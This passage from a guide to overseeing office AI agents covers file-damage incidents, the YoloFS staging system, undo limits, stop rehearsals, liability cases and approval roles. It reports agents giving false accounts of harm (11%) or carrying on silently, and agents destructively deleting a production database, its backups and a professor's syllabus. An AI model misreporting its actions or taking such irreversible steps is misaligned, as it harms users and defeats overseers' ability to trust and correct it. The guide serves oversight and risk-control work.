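Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, but that share is probably too high, since people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

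These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will damage a file, because nobody knows how many runs went well, and people are more likely to write about a lost drive than a file they restored in a minute. Office files may be easier to recover if they are in a shared store with version history, but an office agent can also do things that programmers' tools rarely do, such as emailing a customer. The problem extends beyond code. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

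### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that makes an agent's changes provisional. It works like this:

1. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
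3. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Undo can't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The user's answer can become a rule that applies to that file whichever command the agent uses to open it.

The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one tool meant to tidy up code also deleted two documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes as normal in the remaining three, but the original files stayed safe until the user decided.

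In those three cases, a person would still have had to read the list of changes, and the test didn't measure whether people do. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is in undoing mistakes. A script answered the prompts in these tests.

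YoloFS runs only on Linux and doesn't cover email or files in a cloud store, so the distributor can't simply install it, but it can copy the idea. The agent works on a copy of the supplier sheet, a script lists every cell that differs from the original, and the analyst checks the list before replacing the original with the copy. Stopping a run halfway also leaves the original unchanged.

A consultant interviewed by IT Brew used a similar arrangement for a cleaning company, whose agent decided whether each completed job should update an old record or create a new one. He worried that the agent would overwrite good records, which could affect people's pay, so he added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary folder. Ordinary software could probably collect them more predictably.

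### Which office actions a company can undo

Staging works only for changes the company can hold back. For everything else, the distributor should find out before the agent's first run how to reverse each action.

| Action | How to undo it | What the undo doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore an earlier version from the version history | It may also remove colleagues' later edits |
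| Delete a file or email | Recover it before the retention period ends | Nothing comes back after the period, or if the agent has permanently emptied the trash |
| Share a file with someone | Remove the access | The person may already have read or copied the file |
| Send an email | Nothing; send a correction | The recipient still has the first message |
| Enter an order in a supplier's portal | Ask the supplier to cancel it | The supplier may refuse |

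Software that reverses an agent's changes has the same limits. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that uses snapshots to roll back files, databases and settings. One of its managers told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the customer's control are harder to undo. The admission is more believable because Rubrik has an interest in making rollback sound easy.

Organizations need to test whether deletions can be undone through the agent's own connection, because the same action may be reversible in one place and permanent in another. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, along with its backups. The hosting company, Railway, allowed 48 hours to undo deletions made in its web dashboard, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where the deletion took effect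 immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same 48-hour period to the interface.

The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so one command removed both. The distributor should therefore keep its saved copy of the supplier sheet somewhere the agent has no permission to write, such as a folder that only IT can change. If the copy is in the Suppliers folder with the original, a faulty run could delete both.

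### Rehearsing a bad run

The harm a long run does depends on how quickly somebody stops it. Suppose an agent deletes a file every two seconds, and the analyst takes 60 seconds to notice and another 90 to halt it. The agent will have deleted 75 files. If practice cuts the halting time to 30 seconds, it will have deleted 45. Practice would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the whole incident took nine seconds. Only a limit on what the agent may delete can prevent that kind of damage.

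The distributor can rehearse with false data in half a day:

1. IT creates a test mailbox and a folder with 50 fake price lists, and keeps a second copy where the agent can't reach it. The test agent gets permission to edit, delete, share and send, because the rehearsal is about what happens when a limit fails.
2. The agent's task is to edit 40 of the lists, delete five, share the folder with a test account and email a colleague in IT. A second run is on the schedule for an hour later.
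3. Partway through, an observer says "stop" and starts a clock. Someone other than the analyst has to halt the run, because she may be on holiday when it really happens. The time to halt ends at the last successful tool call in the log.
4. The stand-in works through the rest of the response order. IT then checks whether the scheduled run starts, and whether an old session can still open the folder.
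5. IT restores the files and compares them with the protected copy. The time to restore runs from the halt until every file matches.
6. In a separate run that nobody halts, IT withdraws the agent's consent and times how long its calls keep succeeding. A halted agent makes no calls, so the first run can't show this.

In an invented example of a first attempt, the run had edited 30 lists and deleted all five by the time it stopped.

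| Measure | Result | What the distributor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | 3 minutes 20 seconds, because the stand-in opened the wrong session first | It writes a one-page guide with a picture of the stop button |
| Calls after IT withdrew consent | They succeeded for another 41 minutes | It asks the mail provider how to cancel access tokens at once |
| Scheduled run | It started on time | It adds "pause the schedule" to the first step |
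| Time to restore | 33 of the 35 files after 55 minutes; the other two had no version history | It keeps every price list in the shared file store |

The distributor has to record this attempt as a failure because the time-to-restore target requires all 35 files to match, and the stand-in recovered 94% of them. It can set the target by working backwards from the real job's deadline. If the report runs at 7 am and the managers meet at 2 pm, the company has seven hours to notice the fault, restore the sheet and make the slides by hand.

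A second rehearsal a month later would show whether the changes worked. After that, the distributor should repeat the rehearsal every six months and whenever the vendor changes where tasks run, with a different person pressing the stop button each time.

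## Who answers for what an agent does

Some harm, such as a payment to the wrong account, remains after the distributor has stopped an agent and restored its files. The loss could fall on the employee who made the request, the distributor, the agent's vendor or the publisher of any plugin the agent used. The law differs between countries, and courts have decided very few cases about agents, so the distributor needs a lawyer to read its contracts.

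Suppose the distributor, which is in the EU, has added a second agent that sends payment instructions to its bank. The distributor owes a supplier €48,000. A payments clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice and approves the prompt, but the agent gives the bank a stranger's account number. The wrong number might have come from a forged email, a misread invoice or a faulty plugin. By the time the supplier complains, the money has gone.

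### What each party could owe

The table shows the usual starting points, which a contract or a national law may change.

| Party | Contract | Negligence | Data protection | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Her employment contract | Outsiders normally claim against her employer | She normally acts for the company | Whether approving an uninformative prompt is careless |
| Distributor | It still owes the supplier | It must take reasonable care towards outsiders | It answers for how its agent uses personal data | How much supervision of an agent counts as reasonable care |
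| Vendor | Its terms with the distributor, usually with a cap | Hard to prove, especially for purely financial loss | It answers for its own duties and for ignoring instructions | Whether it owes a duty of care for an action its model chose |
| Plugin publisher | Its licence, which may exclude liability | Possible if the plugin caused the loss; fraud if it did so on purpose | It depends on what data the publisher receives | Whether the publisher of a free plugin owes its users any care |

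The distributor probably still owes the €48,000, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt to somebody else. Under EU payment rules, a bank that pays the account number it received has generally carried out the order correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The distributor therefore bears the whole loss unless it can show why another party should share it.

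To do that in negligence, the distributor generally has to prove that the other party owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and caused the loss. It has a case against the publisher if the records described earlier show that the agent read the correct account number and a plugin then changed two digits. If the records show only that a payment went out, the distributor will struggle to prove a claim against anyone.

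Data-protection law applies only if the instruction involved personal data, for example because the supplier is a sole trader. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the distributor would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor would normally be its processor, which handles the data on its behalf. If personal data reached the wrong person, the distributor may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it. A person who suffers damage can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for it, and the responsible parties then divide the cost.

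### Contracts that an agent makes

An agent may also commit the distributor to a new obligation, for example by ordering 1,000 pallets instead of 100. Laws written long before language models existed cover part of this problem. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version, which the state's General Court publishes as *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The distributor couldn't escape the order merely because its agent placed it with a supplier's ordering software without anyone knowing.

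Federal law has a similar provision on electronic agents, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004). It protects a contract made by an agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that writes about web agents, points out that the statute doesn't define when an action is legally attributable.

The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, gave a clearer answer in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract first follow any procedure they have agreed for deciding whose action an automated system's action is. If they have none, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, who can't disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected. In the case of the pallets, that person would presumably be the distributor rather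 than the analyst, since she was acting for the company.

According to UNCITRAL's commentary, the model law covers AI systems whose output varies, and a system is still covered if a human supervises it. The law applies to carrying out a contract as well as making one, which probably includes paying an invoice. But a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 also applies only between the parties to the contract, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between the distributor and its agent's vendor.

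The distributor may not have to pay for 1,000 pallets even if the order is attributed to it. Ordinary rules on mistakes may release it, particularly if the supplier knew that the distributor never buys more than 100. A cheaper protection is a term in the distributor's contracts that no order above €10,000 and no change of bank details takes effect until a named person has confirmed it by phone.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard wording for such clauses for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Their 28 May version was a working draft that the institute had not approved, so a company shouldn't copy it without legal advice.

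### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software says is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused him the refund.

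Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The tribunal held that he didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

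A supplier could make a similar argument if it shipped more goods because the distributor's agent said payment had gone through. But the case is weaker support than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with only superficial analysis. Air Canada never explained what kind of software the chatbot was. The chatbot also only answered a question, whereas an office agent takes actions.

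The tribunal also didn't decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so the defence failed for lack of proof. The distributor should keep a dated copy of every contract and set of terms that covers its agents, because the online version may have changed by the time of a dispute.

### An agent using somebody's login

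A more recent American case concerned an agent acting inside a customer's account. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a signed-in user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. A district court banned the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

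The assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The appeals judges concluded from this that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The law applies to people and companies, and they held that the assistant was neither. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

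The law firm WSGR calls this the first federal appeals court decision on how that anti-hacking law applies to agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

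The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the question of access, on the evidence so far. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for negligence, and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. The decision therefore does not establish that users answer for everything their agents do.

The ruling may not cover the distributor's set-up. An agent in the analyst's browser resembles Comet, but a cloud agent's connectors can call an outside service directly from the vendor's servers, and the judges relied on there being no such contact in Comet's case. Most connectors run with the outside service's permission, so this kind of dispute is less likely.

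Websites can still set their own rules, and the judges pointed out that Amazon could regulate access through its terms for users. If a supplier's portal forbids automated ordering, the distributor could break its contract with the supplier by letting an agent log in as the analyst. The distributor should check the portal's terms first and stop if the supplier objects. In an earlier case, the same court held a company liable because it kept generating messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

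### What vendor and publisher terms usually leave to the customer

Business software contracts usually make the customer responsible for how it uses the product and limit what the vendor has to pay if something goes wrong. A common limit is the fees from the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms both had a cap of this kind in 2025. If the distributor paid €30 a month for each of its five pilot users, a year's fees would be €1,800, less than 4% of the lost €48,000. The distributor would have to prove that the vendor was liable to receive even that amount.

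Vendors often promise to defend customers against certain claims, but these promises typically concern copyright and wouldn't help with a misdirected payment. Preview features and third-party software may have weaker protection or none. Before signing, the distributor should ask:

- Does the vendor accept any responsibility for an action that an employee didn't approve, or that its own automatic reviewer approved?
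- Does a plugin in the vendor's marketplace count as the vendor's product or as somebody else's?
- Is there a higher limit for leaks of personal data?
- Which records will the vendor hand over in a dispute, and how long does it keep them?

A company with 400 employees may not be able to change these terms, but it can use the answers to decide what the agent is allowed to do. If it could recover at most €1,800, it shouldn't let the agent make a €48,000 payment on the assumption that the vendor shares the risk.

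Publishers of free plugins usually offer less. Open-source licences commonly provide the software "as is", without any warranty, and a hostile publisher may be impossible to find. New EU product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, so they wouldn't repay the distributor. The distributor should ask its insurer whether its policy covers a payment sent by an agent, because some policies may cover only fraud or mistakes by people.

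### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI systems for purposes it lists as high-risk. Whether these duties apply to an organisation using an office agent depends mainly on the job the agent does. The list includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and monitoring employees' performance. It doesn't include making slides about supplier prices or ordinary invoice handling. If the distributor used an agent to turn the analyst's checking times into a performance score, it would probably be using a high-risk system.

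An exception covers systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. An agent that converts CVs into a single format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants wouldn't. The exception never applies if the system profiles individuals.

An employer that adapts a general office agent for hiring may become its provider under the Act, with more duties than a user has. This happens if the employer changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer then has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and have it assessed against the Act's requirements. A personnel manager could put the distributor in this position in an afternoon by writing a skill that scores applicants. It would be safer to buy a product intended for hiring, or not to use the office agent on applicants at all.

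For high-risk uses, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They need to understand what the system can't do and be alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system. A recruiter who can only click "approve" on a ranked list, with no time to open the applications, probably doesn't meet this standard.

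The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data-protection and discrimination law already apply to hiring, so the delay is not permission to automate rejections. The distributor could use the time to search its agent registry for skills that handle job applications or staff reviews.

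### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to publish guidance on AI agents in general. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Its four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and preparing users to act responsibly. The part on accountability calls on organisations to divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and with vendors.

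In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed a narrower problem in a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. It asked for views on how to identify an agent, control its access and link its actions to a person. Such measures would help the distributor prove which agent sent the payment instruction and on whose authority, but they wouldn't determine who pays.

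Neither document is a law, so following one doesn't protect a company from a claim. The Singapore framework is more useful for deciding who does what, while NIST's work will matter more to the vendors that build sign-in systems. A court might one day consult such guidance to decide what a careful company would have done, so the distributor has good reason to write down which parts it follows and why it leaves out the others.

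### Assigning the duties

Inside the company, each duty needs one named person, with a deputy to cover holidays. The analyst can own the monthly report agent, but the owner of a payment agent should be someone who can accept a €48,000 risk.

| Role | Who it is for the payment agent | What this person answers for | What this person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Finance manager | Whether an agent should do the job, and within what limits | Authority to stop the agent |
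| Administrator | A named person in IT | Settings that match the owner's limits, including after updates | The limits in writing, and time to test them |
| Plugin reviewer | A colleague who can read code | The review, and a record of the exact version reviewed | The right to refuse a plugin |
| Approving employee | A payments clerk who didn't request the payment | Checking the payee, amount and account against a separate source | The facts, enough time and the right to refuse |

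The distributor can test this list on the lost €48,000. If a forged email changed the bank details, the failure is the finance manager's unless he had required a phone call to the supplier, which the clerk should then have made. If a plugin altered the number, the reviewer should check whether the fault was in the version he approved. If a different version was running, the administrator has to explain how it got there. A case that falls under nobody's duties points to a gap in the list.

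Tomašev and colleagues argue that when one person gives another a task, responsibility and authority should pass with it. They want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an external email. In an office, this could mean that the agent waits to take such an action until a named person takes responsibility for it.

One useful idea from the study of human organisations is the authority gradient, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that people don't speak up. A clerk at a distributor may see that the account number is new and still approve the payment because the finance director asked for it. The distributor should let her refuse without the director's consent and give her somebody else to call.

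Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. Nobody can give a general figure for agents, because it depends on how difficult and risky the work is. The distributor could start each approver with one agent and add another agent only if she still catches planted mistakes.

### Why the person who gains shouldn't approve alone

In the example, the same clerk requested the payment and approved it. A dishonest clerk could have entered her own account number and approved that too. Accountants have long separated these steps for this reason. Using an agent doesn't remove the need for that separation and may increase it, because a payment that three people once handled can now go from request to bank in a minute.

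Honest employees have a conflict of interest as well. A buyer whose bonus depends on closing an order by Friday wants the agent to finish, and may treat the prompt as a formality. Even without a bonus, someone who has just asked for a payment expects to see it and may not look closely at the account number. The agent probably won't make up for this, since current systems tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule.

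A second approver helps most if she checks independently. If two people each missed 40% of the bad payments, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person assumes the first has checked, the figure stays close to 40%. She should compare the payment with the supplier's known bank details before she sees what her colleague decided.

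The objection to a second check is the time it takes. If the distributor makes 200 payments a month and each check takes five minutes, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. The distributor could limit the second check to payments above €10,000 and payments to new or changed accounts. If there are 15 of these a month, they take 75 minutes to check. A fraudster could stay below the threshold, but any payment to a new account would still get a second check.

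### Whether to blame the employee who clicked "approve"

Some managers will want to hold the approving employee responsible, and they have a case. She was the last person who could have stopped the payment. She may have known something the agent didn't, such as that the supplier had used the same bank branch for ten years. If careless approvals have no consequences, people have less reason to read the next prompt. The company also hired her to exercise judgement, and it would have held her responsible if she had typed the wrong account number herself.

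The argument against blaming the clerk starts with how her job was designed. The company chose the agent, the number of prompts and the time she had for each, and the vendor decided what the prompt showed. Careless approval is common enough in experiments and surveys that a company should expect it. If the prompt read "Pay invoice 2217?" and left out the new account number, her click shows only that she agreed to pay the invoice. Blaming her also lets the company avoid fixing the prompt, so the next clerk may make the same mistake. Employees who expect punishment will also report errors later, when the bank has less chance of recovering the money.

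The second argument seems stronger in most cases, but discipline is fair if the prompt showed the problem, the clerk had time to check and authority to refuse, and she knowingly skipped a check that the company had trained her to do. If any of these conditions was missing, the business owner should answer for the failure and change the process. If a clerk approves a payment to her own account, the company should treat it as fraud.

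None of this changes what the distributor owes the supplier. An employer generally answers to outsiders for mistakes its employees make at work, and many countries limit how much it can recover from an employee who was merely careless. The distributor should write its rule on blame before the first payment goes wrong and show it to the clerks who will click "approve". A clerk who thinks the rule is unfair can then refuse the role or ask for a better prompt.
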